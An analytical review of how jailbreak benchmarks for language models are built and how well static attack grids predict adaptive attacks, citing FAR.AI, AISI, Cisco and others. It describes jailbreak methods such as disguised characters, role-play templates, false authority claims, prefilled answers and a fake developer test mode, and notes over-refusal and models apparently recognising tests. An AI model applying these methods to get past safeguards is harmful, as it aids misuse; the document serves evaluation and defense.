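Llama refused 99% of disguised requests, whether they were harmful or harmless, so its refusals under this disguise carried no information about harm. A benchmark that sent only the harmful ones would still rank it first. Mistral refused far more harmful requests when they were disguised, which a grid would record as a negative Resilience Gap, but its refusals of harmless requests rose even more, from 1% to 63%.

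The researchers also put ordinary, readable text inside the template. On two of the four models, the template, not the altered characters, caused the loss of discrimination, which is consistent with those models reacting to the attack's form. This doesn't show that they had been trained on that attack, since a model might react the same way to any unusual format.

The results also depend on the disguise. When requests were disguised with another alphabet, Llama refused 59% of harmful requests and 41% of harmless ones. Mistral refused everything, but it couldn't read that alphabet. Testers therefore need to check that a model can read requests in a given disguise before they interpret its refusals.

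Testing harmless requests can also reveal progress. Zhang, Xu and colleagues followed one model through successive stages of training. It became much better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, as the gap between its refusal rates for the two grew from 20 points to 46. Its refusal rate for disguised harmful requests alone fell from 99% to 94%, which looks like a slight decline.

Some developers might reasonably refuse all text in lookalike characters, because few legitimate users send it. That argument is much weaker for role-play, which people use for fiction, teaching and games. A benchmark that reports both refusal rates lets readers judge the trade-off.

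### Private tests and BenchRisk

The obvious remedy for contamination is to keep the test secret. In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) give benchmarks credit for secrecy in BenchRisk, their scoring system. They listed 196 precautions against 57 ways a benchmark could mislead its users. One of their five scores, *longevity*, covers failures that develop over time.

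BenchRisk assigns each possible failure a severity between 0 and 1 and an initial likelihood of 1, then multiplies the two to get the risk. For example, letting developers run a test as often as they like has a severity of 0.8, so its initial risk is 0.8. Restricting access reduces the likelihood by 70%, which lowers the risk to 0.24, and the benchmark earns the difference of 0.56 points. BenchRisk adds up these points and converts the total to a scale from 0 to 100.

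Half of the 26 benchmarks scored 5 or less for longevity. Anthropic Red Team scored 5, and BBQ, a test of social bias, scored 0. AILuminate, MLCommons' benchmark of plain harmful requests, scored highest with 75, followed by the private version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, with 52. Both withhold their test material. AILuminate also keeps its judge private, because a developer with a copy could block every answer the judge would mark as unsafe and get a perfect score without changing the model.

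These scores measure precautions rather than how long a benchmark stayed useful. They rest on expert judgement, and some of BenchRisk's creators also worked on AILuminate. McGregor and colleagues compared longevity scores with the speed of progress on seven benchmarks and found slower progress on private ARC-AGI than on the others, but they say the sample is far too small to support a conclusion.

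Keeping test prompts secret also has drawbacks. Academic researchers usually publish their data so that others can reproduce the results, and outsiders can't find mislabelled prompts they can't see. MLCommons compromises with AILuminate, which has a public practice set and a private official set, with a combined total of more than 24,000 prompts in each language. If a model did much better on the practice set than on an equally difficult official set, contamination would be a likely explanation.

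Keeping the prompts private also gives little protection if the operators are public. A developer who has read the same research as the benchmark's designers can generate thousands of similar attacks and train on them without seeing the test. Releasing new versions regularly helps, but it makes scores harder to compare between years.

### Regenerating the prompts

In *Jailbreak Distillation* (JBDistill), Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) generate new benchmark versions automatically. They start with 200 harmful requests from HarmBench and run existing attack methods on four small development models to produce candidate prompts. They then use a program to select 500 of these, favouring prompts that worked on several of the development models. Every model under test gets the same 500 prompts, so the comparison is fair and the compute-intensive search happens only once.

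The most effective version succeeded 81.8% of the time on ten other models, compared with 18.4% for the plain HarmBench requests. But a harder test isn't always better at separating models. The researchers counted two models as separated if their 95% confidence intervals didn't overlap. HarmBench separated 34 of the 45 pairs, while the most effective new version separated only 32, because nearly all the models did badly on it. A version that chose the best prompts for each harmful request succeeded 73.3% of the time and separated 38 pairs.

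When the researchers generated a replacement set that reused none of the earlier prompts, only about four of the 45 pairs among the ten models changed order. A benchmark could therefore replace all its prompts and still rank models fairly consistently, so replacement is a practical remedy for contamination by individual prompts.

It helps less with the other problems. New prompts from the same attack methods still resemble the old ones, so somebody has to keep adding new methods. The researchers describe JBDistill as a complement to red-teaming, not a replacement for it. They also didn't measure over-refusal. Llama 2 7B had a relatively low attack success rate on their benchmark, and they suggest this is because the model is very conservative. Earlier work had found that it often refuses harmless requests.

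Public contests can supply operators that nobody has published, but they require prize money, expert time and verification of the winning entries. McGregor and colleagues add that contest organizers have strong reasons to protect their test material, but contests often end on a fixed date, so they don't automatically produce a lasting benchmark. Contest items are also biased against the model that contestants attacked. In the first round of Adversarial NLI, the target model scored 0% on the resulting test because the test contained only questions it had got wrong. A fairer benchmark would collect attacks against several models and test each model only on attacks developed against the others.

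### Why saturation misleads more in safety

If a model solves every problem in a valid, uncontaminated capability test, it can probably solve most similar problems too, but a saturated attack set shows only that those attacks fail.

If a model passes all 500 items in a test, and the items are a random sample of the tasks users will bring, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate on such tasks is below 0.6%. The same calculation works for 500 failed jailbreaks only if future attackers pick at random from the same source. An attacker who knows that the old jailbreaks no longer work will try something else. Expert reviewers in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) similarly warned that benchmark scores understate real risk, and described passing the benchmarks as clearing "basic functionality".

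Blocking known attacks is still worthwhile because it makes misuse harder. Most people who misuse a chatbot probably copy a jailbreak instead of inventing one, so a model that blocks known jailbreaks will stop many of these people. Those who continue need more skill, time or money. Testers can directly estimate how much an attack requires, as FAR.AI did for four models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*.

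A saturated attack set can't measure how much effort it takes to break a model. Two models could both block every old attack, even if an amateur could break one in an hour and the other would take an expert weeks.

Old attacks are most useful as a *regression test*, which checks that a new version hasn't brought back a fault that developers already fixed. OpenAI uses jailbreaks from earlier testing periods this way for GPT-6 Astra. The minimum acceptable score is then 100%, and developers can use any failure to find what to repair. Saturation doesn't harm such a test, as long as nobody presents the perfect score as evidence about new attacks.

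## Do grid scores predict which models hold up?

A test can badly underestimate how often attackers succeed and still rank models correctly. Suppose three models give unsafe answers to 2%, 4% and 8% of the attacks in a grid, and skilled attackers later succeed against them 40%, 60% and 90% of the time. A company could have used the grid scores to choose among the three models, but a developer could not have relied on them to decide whether its model was safe enough to release, because they understate the risk by a factor of more than ten.

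Much evidence shows that fixed attacks misestimate how robust a model is, but there is far less evidence on whether they rank models correctly, because that requires testing the same models with both fixed and adaptive attacks. The simplest measure of ranking is the share of pairs of models that the grid puts in the right order, which would be about half by guessing. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so a tau of 0.6 means that 80% of pairs are right. Spearman's correlation is the correlation between the two lists of ranks and, like tau, runs from −1 to 1.

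### FAR.AI's random and expert attacks

The best evidence that a cheap fixed test can rank models comes from FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). In July 2026, it tested whether four developers' flagship models would help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive and cyber attacks. Its attacks drew on 67 components: 23 core strategies that carry the harmful request, 21 additions such as a persona or a false claim of authority, 17 ways to transform the content and six scripted follow-up messages. These make more than 100 million valid combinations, or variants.

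The researchers drew 1,000 variants at random. An experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to find their weaknesses) then built another 500 by hand. A variant counts as a *universal jailbreak* if it works on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of the five domains.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random variants | Rate | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert variants | Rate |
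|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 6.3% | 385 | 77% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 1.8% | 231 | 46% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

The random test understated the expert's success rate by a factor of 12 for Grok and 26 for Gemini, but it ranked the two correctly and separated these weak models from the two strong ones. The expert raised the odds that a variant was universal by almost the same factor for both weak models, about 50 for Grok and 47 for Gemini. If that factor held for other models, a tester could estimate the expert's success rate from the random one. Two models are far too few to establish this, and the margin of error on Gemini's factor alone runs from about 28 to 77.

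Because the random variants mix components independently, Timm and colleagues could estimate how much each one raises or lowers the success rate, which is its main effect in a factorial design. The five components that the expert favoured most, relative to random selection, all raised the success rate. Five that the expert left out had little effect or lowered it. A tester with no experience of jailbreaking could therefore have used the random results to make many of the expert's choices.

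Timm and colleagues then compared average success rates in each domain. Across the ten pairings of the two weak models with the five domains, the random and expert rates had a Spearman correlation of 0.93. They conclude that the expert exploited the same weak points more effectively rather than finding different ones.

That conclusion is weaker than it looks because the expert had to use the same 67 components and spread the variants evenly over the same 23 core strategies, which left little opportunity to find a different kind of weakness. The expert also wrote a fixed list that was not tailored to any model. The comparison therefore shows that results on a random selection of static attacks predict results on a well-chosen one. Neither set involved an iterative search against the model.

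The sample is also small. The ten points come from only two models, so they are not ten independent tests of whether scores predict how models compare. A test that ranked the four models at random would have had a one in six chance of identifying the two weak ones, and a one in 12 chance of also putting those two in the right order. The developers' previous models add a little support, since Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also had no universal jailbreaks in either set.

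### A judge that misses jailbreaks

The same automated judge also scored both sets of attacks, which can make their results agree more than they should. Against human labels on 600 answers, the judge missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of failed ones. It missed 33% in biology but only 11.4% in cyber. Missing more jailbreaks in one domain lowers that domain's score for both the random and the expert attacks, which raises the correlation between them.

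The misses also make the 75% threshold stricter than it appears. If a variant truly succeeds on a share *t* of requests, these error rates imply that the judge will record a success on

0.764*t* + 0.023(1 − *t*)

of them. For this to reach 75%, *t* has to be about 98%. In biology, even a variant that worked every time would be expected to score only 67% and miss the threshold.

The judge can't be that strict in practice, because the expert's variants included ten universal biology jailbreaks for an earlier model, Grok 4.3. The judge is probably less likely to miss the detailed answers that a strong jailbreak produces. But the expert set had no universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, and some of that apparent improvement could be due to the judge's errors. FAR.AI argues that these errors don't affect comparisons between models. This seems right for a difference as large as 385 versus zero,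 but less certain for small differences between versions or domains.

### What a score of zero allows

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored zero, so the count of universal jailbreaks doesn't place one above the other. A score of zero also doesn't mean that a model has no universal jailbreaks. When 1,000 random draws produce no successes, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (at 95% confidence). If the draws were uniform over 100 million variants, each model could have up to about 300,000 universal jailbreaks.

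The researchers divided the draws evenly between the 23 core strategies, so the draws weren't quite uniform. Each strategy received only about 43 random variants, so the upper limit for any single strategy is nearly 7%. A strategy could therefore have many working variants that the test missed.

The expert set is probably better evidence of strength. Zero successes in 500 gives an upper limit of about 0.6% on the success rate for the kind of variants the expert chose. If expert selection raised the odds 50-fold for these models, as it did for the weak ones, the rate among random variants would be below about 0.012%. That extrapolation is speculative, and even at that rate, up to about 12,000 in every 100 million variants could still work for an attacker.

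Timm and colleagues converted the random results into dollar costs. An attacker with their toolkit would spend about $58 to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost at $24 for Grok's cyber domain alone and more than $14,000 for the two models where the search found nothing. Other ways of calculating the costs changed the amounts but not the ranking.

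The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound, so it depends partly on how many attacks FAR.AI tried. If the researchers had tried 10,000 random variants without success, the bound would have been roughly ten times higher for the same models. The prices also assume that the attacker already has the toolkit, and they exclude iterative attacks, which FAR.AI postponed because of their cost but considers particularly effective against the most robust models. A static test is therefore least informative about how the strongest models rank.

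FAR.AI's *Minimal Standard for Safeguards* takes account of this by drawing conclusions mainly from failure. The standard requires that no known or easily discovered jailbreak of the listed types can reliably get practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. A model that fails lacks protection that competitors already provide, but one that passes may still be insecure. This approach is sensible because the test identifies weak models much better than it ranks strong ones. It also suits the threat, because an attacker refused by one model can try another, and will get help if any capable model is easy to break.

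### DeepSeek and Kimi

DeepSeek-V4-Pro looked robust in MLCommons' grid, where it was one of three models with a negative Resilience Gap. A few months earlier, FAR.AI had broken its safeguards almost completely. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found that the model refused every direct request for help with weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism. They then tried three attacks through DeepSeek's own service.

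| Attack | Attacker's time | Success rate | What the attacker must control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak for an earlier model, unmodified | 15 minutes | 100% | The user's message |
| Claim of special authority | 45 minutes | 99.6% | The user's message and the system message |
| Invented safety assessment at the start of the answer | 150 minutes | 99.6% | Both messages and the opening of the model's answer |

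The success rates are averages over all the domains, and every attack succeeded at least 98% of the time in each one. Two of the three attacks need more than the single user message that MLCommons' threat model allows. A *system message* contains standing instructions that a model normally trusts more than the user's. Some services also let a customer write the opening of the model's answer, which is called *prefilling*.

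The public jailbreak undermines the grid scores more because it needs only a user message. It imitates a test mode for developers, and its creator had posted it on social media for DeepSeek-V3.2. For example, a model that gives unsafe answers to 11% of plain requests and an average of 9% under 11 attacks has a Resilience Gap of −2 points. Adding a twelfth attack that always works raises the average to (11 × 9 + 100) / 12 = 16.6% and the gap to +5.6 points. Omitting one prompt can therefore make a model appear safer under attack when it is clearly less safe.

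The gap is also a questionable way to rank models. A model that fails on 20% of plain requests and 18% of attacked ones has a gap of −2 points, while one that fails on 2% and 5% has a gap of 3. The second model is much safer under attack but looks less resilient by this measure. Maple and colleagues warn that a model with weaker baseline safety may show a smaller fall, and they treat baseline safety and robustness as separate properties. The unsafe rate under attack seems a better candidate than the gap for predicting which model holds up.

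Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, showed a similar collapse in November 2026. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) report in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that it complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% when they prefilled its answer with the same short text every time. The negative gap for Kimi K2.6 in MLCommons' grid doesn't contradict this result, because K2.6 is an older model.

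None of these attacks changed in response to the model's answers, so they are not evidence that adaptive attackers overturn grid rankings. They show that a static test can miss a static attack if its designers leave out the right operator or input channel. Even the DeepSeek comparison is imperfect, because FAR.AI and MLCommons used different requests, harm categories and judges, and may have tested different versions of the model.

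The results do suggest that rankings have limited use. If one short text gets nearly 100% compliance from both DeepSeek and Kimi, their order on a grid hardly matters to a determined attacker. It might still matter for casual misuse, or for a company that runs the model on its own servers and prevents users from prefilling answers.

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) tested a later DeepSeek version against adaptive jailbreaks, which lowered safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the domain. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment but had no power to revise or veto it. A set of external guardrails improved robustness by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology.

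These differences are large enough to reorder models. Suppose one model scores 90 in a static test and another scores 80. If adaptive attacks lower the first score by 65 points and the second by 40, the scores become 25 and 40. Guardrails could then reverse the order again. Concordia AI reports that DeepSeek with guardrails was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models, but that its weak resistance without them remained a concern. Products built from these models therefore may not rank in the same order as the models themselves.

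### Single messages and conversations

Cisco, which sells AI security products, has published one of the larger sets of paired results. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models with 2,006 single-message attacks each. They also ran 6,986 attacks within longer conversations, in which the attacker could respond to refusals, adopt a persona or build up to a request gradually. The single-message test resembles a grid, while the conversations allow some adaptation. The table shows nine of the models, with rank 1 for the lowest attack success rate.

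| Model | Single message | Conversation | Rank, single message | Rank, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% | 4 | 8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% | 5 | 7 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% | 6 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% | 7 | 9 |
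| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% | 8 | 5 |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% | 9 | 6 |

The single-message test puts 23 of the 36 pairs (64%) in the same order as the conversation test, which is only a little better than guessing. The Spearman correlation is 0.40, but with only nine models the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.85. Adding four more Claude models, which all had single-message rates between 2.2% and 3.6%, raises the correlation to between 0.5 and 0.63, depending on their exact order.

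The success rates themselves are even harder to predict. Moving from single messages to conversations multiplied the rate by about five for Claude Opus 4.5, nine for GPT-5.4 and four for Gemini 3 Pro, but reduced it by more than half for all three Amazon models, so no single correction factor could convert one score into the other.

Conley and Chang conclude that single-message results are not a reliable proxy for resistance in conversation. But most of the disagreement between the two tests comes from the Amazon models. Without them, the tests agree on 13 of the 15 remaining pairs (87%). Excluding those models after seeing the results doesn't validate the single-message test, but it does show how much the answer depends on which models are in the sample.

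The Amazon results also raise doubts about the conversation test as a measure of adaptive attack. Against Nova Lite, single messages succeeded 64% of the time and conversations 29%. An attacker who can hold a conversation can also send a single message, so an adaptive attacker should succeed at least 64% of the time on the same requests. The two tests used different prompts, and the conversations evidently left out some methods that worked on the Amazon models.

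A rough correction is to take the higher of the two rates for each model. The single-message test then gets 28 of the 36 pairs right, or 78%. Some of that improvement is automatic because the single-message rate is now part of the outcome. Still, the case against static rankings is weaker than it appears from the raw comparison.

The two versions of Grok are a useful test because they are the same model with reasoning on or off. Turning reasoning on lowered the single-message rate by about 10 points and the conversation rate by about 45. The static test correctly predicted which setting was safer but gave little indication of how much safer it would be against a persistent attacker.

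### Is the score measuring safety?

*Construct validity* is how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A grid score might predict adaptive results and still have poor construct validity if the score and the results both reflect something else, most obviously general capability. Large developers tend to have better models, more money for safety training and more people to maintain filters, so a ranking by capability might predict resistance to attack without any safety test.

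Conley and Chang cite *Safetywashing* (2024), a meta-analysis in which Ren and colleagues found that many safety benchmarks correlate closely with general capability and training compute. Static adversarial robustness followed this pattern, but dynamic adversarial robustness had a relatively low correlation with capability. These categories are broad, so the finding is only indirect evidence about jailbreak grids, but it limits how well static scores could predict dynamic ones. For example, if capability had a correlation of 0.8 with static scores and 0.2 with dynamic scores, the correlation between static and dynamic scores could be at most about 0.75 and could be negative.

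Capability can also create a misleading correlation. Suppose grid scores and adaptive results have a correlation of 0.6, which looks respectable, but capability has a correlation of 0.8 with the grid and 0.7 with the adaptive results. The correlation that remains after adjusting for capability is

(0.6 − 0.8 × 0.7) / √((1 − 0.8²)(1 − 0.7²)) ≈ 0.09

If grid scores mostly track capability, a buyer who already knew how capable each model was would learn almost nothing from the grid. Artificial Analysis plots its Safety Index against a measure of intelligence, which at least lets readers look for this pattern. The index is meant to help people choose models, so its value depends on whether the ranking holds up outside the test.

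Capability probably doesn't explain FAR.AI's results, since all four models were their developers' flagships and two still failed badly. Its grid-like test probably detected real differences in safeguards. It is less clear that a grid would detect such differences among models whose safeguards are all fairly good.

Conley and Chang also cite *How should AI safety benchmarks benchmark safety?* (2026), in which Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that many measure proxies for safety instead of safety itself. Refusal is one such proxy. A model may refuse because of the form of an attack, but also because it has noticed it is being tested. Concordia AI saw frequent signs that DeepSeek recognised some well-known behavioural tests, and advises caution in interpreting those results.

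### A study that could settle the question

Existing comparisons test too few models, use some of the same attacks in both tests, or change several things at once. A better study would score many models on a grid, then keep the scores sealed while skilled people attack the same models.

The number of models matters most. The table shows how precisely a study could estimate Kendall's tau if it measured 0.6, using a standard approximation that treats the models as independent.

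| Models | 95% interval for tau | Share of pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 to 0.84 | 58% to 92% |
| 20 | 0.35 to 0.77 | 68% to 88% |
| 40 | 0.44 to 0.72 | 72% to 86% |
| 80 | 0.50 to 0.69 | 75% to 84% |

Ten models are too few to distinguish a nearly useless grid from an excellent one. Forty would be a reasonable minimum, with no more than four from each developer, since models from one developer often share training methods and filters. The researchers should use exactly the same model versions and settings in both tests.

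At least half of the models studied should have grid scores in the safest range, because careful buyers would compare those models. Correlations usually shrink when the range of scores is narrow. If the correlation is 0.8 across all models, but the standard deviation of scores among the safest is only 30% of the overall figure, the correlation within that group falls to about 0.37. A study that included many very weak models could therefore report a high correlation that doesn't help buyers choose between good ones.

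Each attack session could give one person two hours and up to 200 messages to get help with one harmful request. The requests would be new but drawn from the grid's harm categories. Attackers could use anything available to a real customer. They could also use the grid's most successful operators, so that the adaptive test wouldn't be easier than the static one just because attackers lacked a known method. Recording the message at which an attacker first succeeds would also give results for lower limits, such as 10 or 50 messages.

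Twenty sessions per model would require 800 sessions and up to 1,600 hours of work. If 80 attackers each tested ten models in random order, differences in skill would mostly average out. A measured success rate near 30% would have a standard error of about 10 points. If the models' true rates had a standard deviation of 25 points, this noise would shrink the correlation with grid scores by only about 7%. Five sessions per model would take a quarter of the time but shrink the correlation by about 23%, so a grid that predicts well would seem to predict only moderately well.

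Neither the attackers nor the people who judge the answers should know a model's name or grid score. A model's style sometimes reveals its identity, so the researchers should ask attackers at the end to guess which model they attacked. If attackers who guessed correctly succeeded at a different rate from those who guessed wrong, the blinding probably failed.

Before unsealing the scores, the researchers should name one main predictor, preferably the average unsafe rate under attack. They should compare it with simpler predictors: the plain refusal rate, a capability score and the result of one strong public jailbreak. A fair standard would require the lower end of the interval for tau to exceed 0.4, which means at least 70% of pairs are in the right order. The grid scores would also need to have some predictive value among the safest models and after adjusting for capability. The researchers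 should use the version of tau that allows for ties, because several models may score zero.

A good result might not last, because developers could train against the grid's operators once buyers relied on the grid. The researchers would have to repeat at least part of the study on models released after the grid became popular.

Some of the data may already exist. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports fixed tests of chemical and biological misuse on 54 models, and the company also runs public contests in which people attack anonymous models. In a November 2026 contest with 24 models, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Comparing how models rank in the fixed tests and in the contest would be an easy first step. But Gray Swan takes its test attacks from its contests, so the comparison would be fair only if those attacks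 came from contests held before the one being predicted.

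## How can grids and adaptive tests be used together?

Grids run automatically and skilled human attackers are scarce, so it makes sense to run a grid first and use the results to decide what the attackers should target. The attackers also need time to try approaches the grid leaves out, and testers need a way to report how much work each successful attack took.

### A staged evaluation

In the first stage, testers run the grid on every new version of a model, with several tries in each cell, and include harmless requests in the same disguises. They compare the results with those for the previous version to check for regressions, and they identify the cells that are now weakest.

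People or search algorithms then attack the weak cells, starting with the operators that worked best in the grid. A cell's 20% failure rate might reflect occasional lapses, or an attacker might be able to develop the weakness into a universal jailbreak in an hour. The grid also helps check the adaptive test, which should succeed at least as often as the grid's most successful attack on the same requests.

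Other attackers ignore the grid's results and try long conversations, combinations of operators, and input channels such as prefilling. They should also attack some cells that look strong in the most dangerous categories, because a fixed prompt can fail every time on a model that a search breaks easily.

Finally, testers add what they have learned to the next version of the grid. Before they add a column based on a successful prompt, they have to work out why it succeeded, write new prompts that use the same idea, and try them on models other than the one it first worked on. They also keep part of the old grid unchanged so that scores remain comparable between versions.

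OpenAI did part of this for GPT-6 Astra, following its regression tests with new rounds of automated attacks by its latest attacking models.

### Dividing the hours

Suppose a team has 40 hours. It thinks there is a 90% chance that the weak cells contain a serious jailbreak, which would take five hours to find on average. It puts the chance of one outside the grid at 60%, and expects that one to take 20 hours. If the time to find a jailbreak follows an exponential distribution, *w* hours on weak cells and *u* hours outside the grid will produce, on average,

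0.9(1 − e^(−*w*/5)) + 0.6(1 − e^(−*u*/20)) jailbreaks

| Hours on weak cells | Hours outside the grid | Chance of a find in weak cells | Chance of a find outside | Expected finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 90% | 0% | 0.90 |
| 30 | 10 | 90% | 24% | 1.13 |
| 15 | 25 | 86% | 43% | 1.28 |
| 0 | 40 | 0% | 52% | 0.52 |

The first hour on weak cells has about six times as many expected finds as the first hour outside the grid (0.9/5 = 0.18, against 0.6/20 = 0.03). After about nine hours on weak cells, the team has probably found what was there, so another hour on them has no more expected finds than the first hour outside. From then on, the best plan is to spend four hours outside the grid for every hour on weak cells, which gives totals of about 25 hours outside and 15 on weak cells. A team with only nine hours should spend all of them on weak cells.

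The split depends less on the guesses than one might expect. If the chance of a serious jailbreak outside the grid is only 20%, the team should still spend about half of its 40 hours there. Teams can replace the guesses with their own records of hours and findings from earlier rounds. They may also have reason to spend even more time on unexplored approaches, because the developer will probably fix the weak cells before release, and real attackers will then have to look elsewhere.

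### Risk-compute curves

Evaluators usually measure an attack success rate over a fixed number of tries. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) give the example of two models asked to defame a public figure. One complies on the first try and the other on the tenth, but if the attacker is allowed ten tries, the attack success rate is 100% for both. Tries also differ in how much computation they take, so the researchers measure that computation.

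The study measures compute in TFLOPs, or trillions of arithmetic operations. Running a model with *N* parameters on *L* tokens (words or pieces of words) takes about 2*NL* operations, so a model with 7 billion parameters needs about 3.5 TFLOPs to write a 250-token answer. One step of the study's gradient attack tests 128 possible changes to the prompt, which takes about 180 TFLOPs on the same model. This is about fifty times as much compute as writing the answer, a difference that is lost if each counts as one try.

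For a budget of λ tries, the researchers calculate two numbers:

*R*(λ) = share of trials that succeed within λ tries

*C*(λ) = average computation per trial, up to the first success or the last try

A *risk-compute curve* plots *R* against *C* as λ rises, up to ten in this study. If the curve rises steeply near the start, the model takes little computation to break. The main summary figure is the amount of computation at which half of the trials have succeeded.

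The study tested three attacks on ten small open-weight models. One is the gradient attack, one has another language model rewrite the prompt after each refusal, and one picks at random from eight templates. The table gives the TFLOPs needed to reach a 50% success rate on HarmBench requests, with the success rate after ten tries in brackets.

| Model | Gradient attack | Rewriting attack | Templates |
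|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20.0 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 8.2 (99%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 399.7 (73%) | 38.9 (97%) | 22.8 (94%) |
| Qwen3 4B | Not reached (36%) | 31.3 (98%) | 21.2 (86%) |
| Qwen3 4B SafeRL | 189.0 (67%) | 44.8 (75%) | 24.5 (83%) |
| Tülu 3 8B, early training stage | Not reached (31%) | Not reached (42%) | 52.4 (50%) |
| Tülu 3 8B, final version | 503.6 (54%) | 72.4 (79%) | 25.7 (90%) |

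With the gradient attack, the larger Qwen2.5 model took 20 times as much computation to break as the smallest one, but with templates it took less than three times as much, so an attacker would use templates. Tülu 3 became easier to break after an early stage of training, and the final version took only half as much computation to break with templates.

SafeRL is a version of Qwen3 4B with extra safety training. Under the rewriting attack, the original model was safer at small budgets and SafeRL was safer at larger ones, so a test at any single budget would have missed the reversal. Under the gradient attack, the extra training made the model easier to break. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to SafeRL's training on attacks written in natural language, while the gradient attack produces odd strings of text.

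The most useful result for dividing effort is that breaking SafeRL with templates took about five times as much computation on harassment and bullying as on cybercrime. The extra training had also reduced the computation needed to exploit the model on cybercrime and illegal activities, compared with the original. Each template try uses about the same amount of computation, so most of the fivefold difference must come from the number of tries, and a grid that repeated each request could have found it too. This result covers one model and one attack, and the difference may be larger or smaller for other models.

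The absolute compute figures call for more caution. The researchers' formula includes a judge with 8 billion parameters that reads at least 1,800 tokens on average, which should take about 29 TFLOPs per try, but the table lists a total of only 8.2 TFLOPs for the smallest model. The published figures therefore can't all follow from the published formula, though such an error should mostly cancel when comparing harm categories on the same model. "Not reached" means only that ten steps weren't enough, and the gradient attack that Nasr and colleagues describe runs for 500.

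### Expert time

Computation is a poor measure of effort when a person breaks a model by thinking of a clever attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures how long an expert needs to develop a universal jailbreak. A jailbreak counts only if its answers are nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. A universal jailbreak for biological misuse took 10 minutes to find on the earlier system and more than seven hours on the later one. AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

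This is real progress, but the two times measure different work. The 10-minute attack was public, so the expert only had to find and apply it, whereas the seven-hour attack was new. Expert time measures the effort needed to discover a jailbreak, and reusing one takes far less effort.

The time needed to jailbreak a model also varies with the type of harm. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reports that his team at AISI took about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harms. The times differed because the developer had concentrated its defences on biology. Reporting a single time for a whole model would therefore be as misleading as reporting an average over a grid.

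AISI's 2026 results concern cyberattacks. A universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 took six hours to develop, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks of that model in every round of testing, often within hours. These times don't show that progress has stopped, because the harm is different and because, for GPT-5.6, AISI could see the safety monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of its policy and live labels from the filters, none of which a real attacker would have.

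Davies calls expert time a "pretty rough metric". If the time to break a model follows an exponential distribution, one success after seven hours is compatible with a true average anywhere from about two hours to 280. If four independent teams averaged seven hours, the range would narrow to about three to 26 hours. Using several teams would also make the result less dependent on one person's skill, provided they didn't share ideas during the test.

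The hours spent by teams that fail matter just as much. If three teams break a model after 4, 6 and 10 hours and a fourth gives up after 20, the three successful teams took 6.7 hours on average. Dividing all 40 hours by the three successes gives 13.3 hours, which is a much better estimate of the average time needed to break the model, under the same assumption.

Even a large automated search can miss attacks that experts find. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours, or about 80 years on one processor, to look for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. With the best attack from that search, the model initially solved 10% of the tasks in CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity problems, with all safeguards running. After OpenAI made repairs, it solved none with the same attack. AISI's experts still kept finding other attacks, although their inside access makes the comparison unfair.

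### Repeating an adaptive test

Somebody else can rerun a grid next year, but a person who attacks the same model twice will remember the first attempt. One solution is a frozen AI attacker, which keeps the same attacking model, instructions and budget in every test. The rewriting attack in *Risk Under Pressure* uses Qwen2.5 7B in this way. The researchers ran each test with ten random seeds, and most success rates had a margin of error of two points or less. Model rankings on HarmBench and a second benchmark had correlations of at least 0.91. These results show good repeatability, though both benchmarks used the same attacks and judge.

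A frozen attacker also becomes less useful over time, as a fixed set of prompts does. Developers can train against it, and a 7-billion-parameter model is weak against the best current systems. Davies has seen attackers develop more sophisticated methods each time defenders improve. A reasonable compromise is to use a frozen attacker to compare versions and the strongest available attackers to estimate how well a model resists attack now. When the frozen attacker becomes too weak, testers can replace it and run the old and new attackers on the same models to link the two sets of results.

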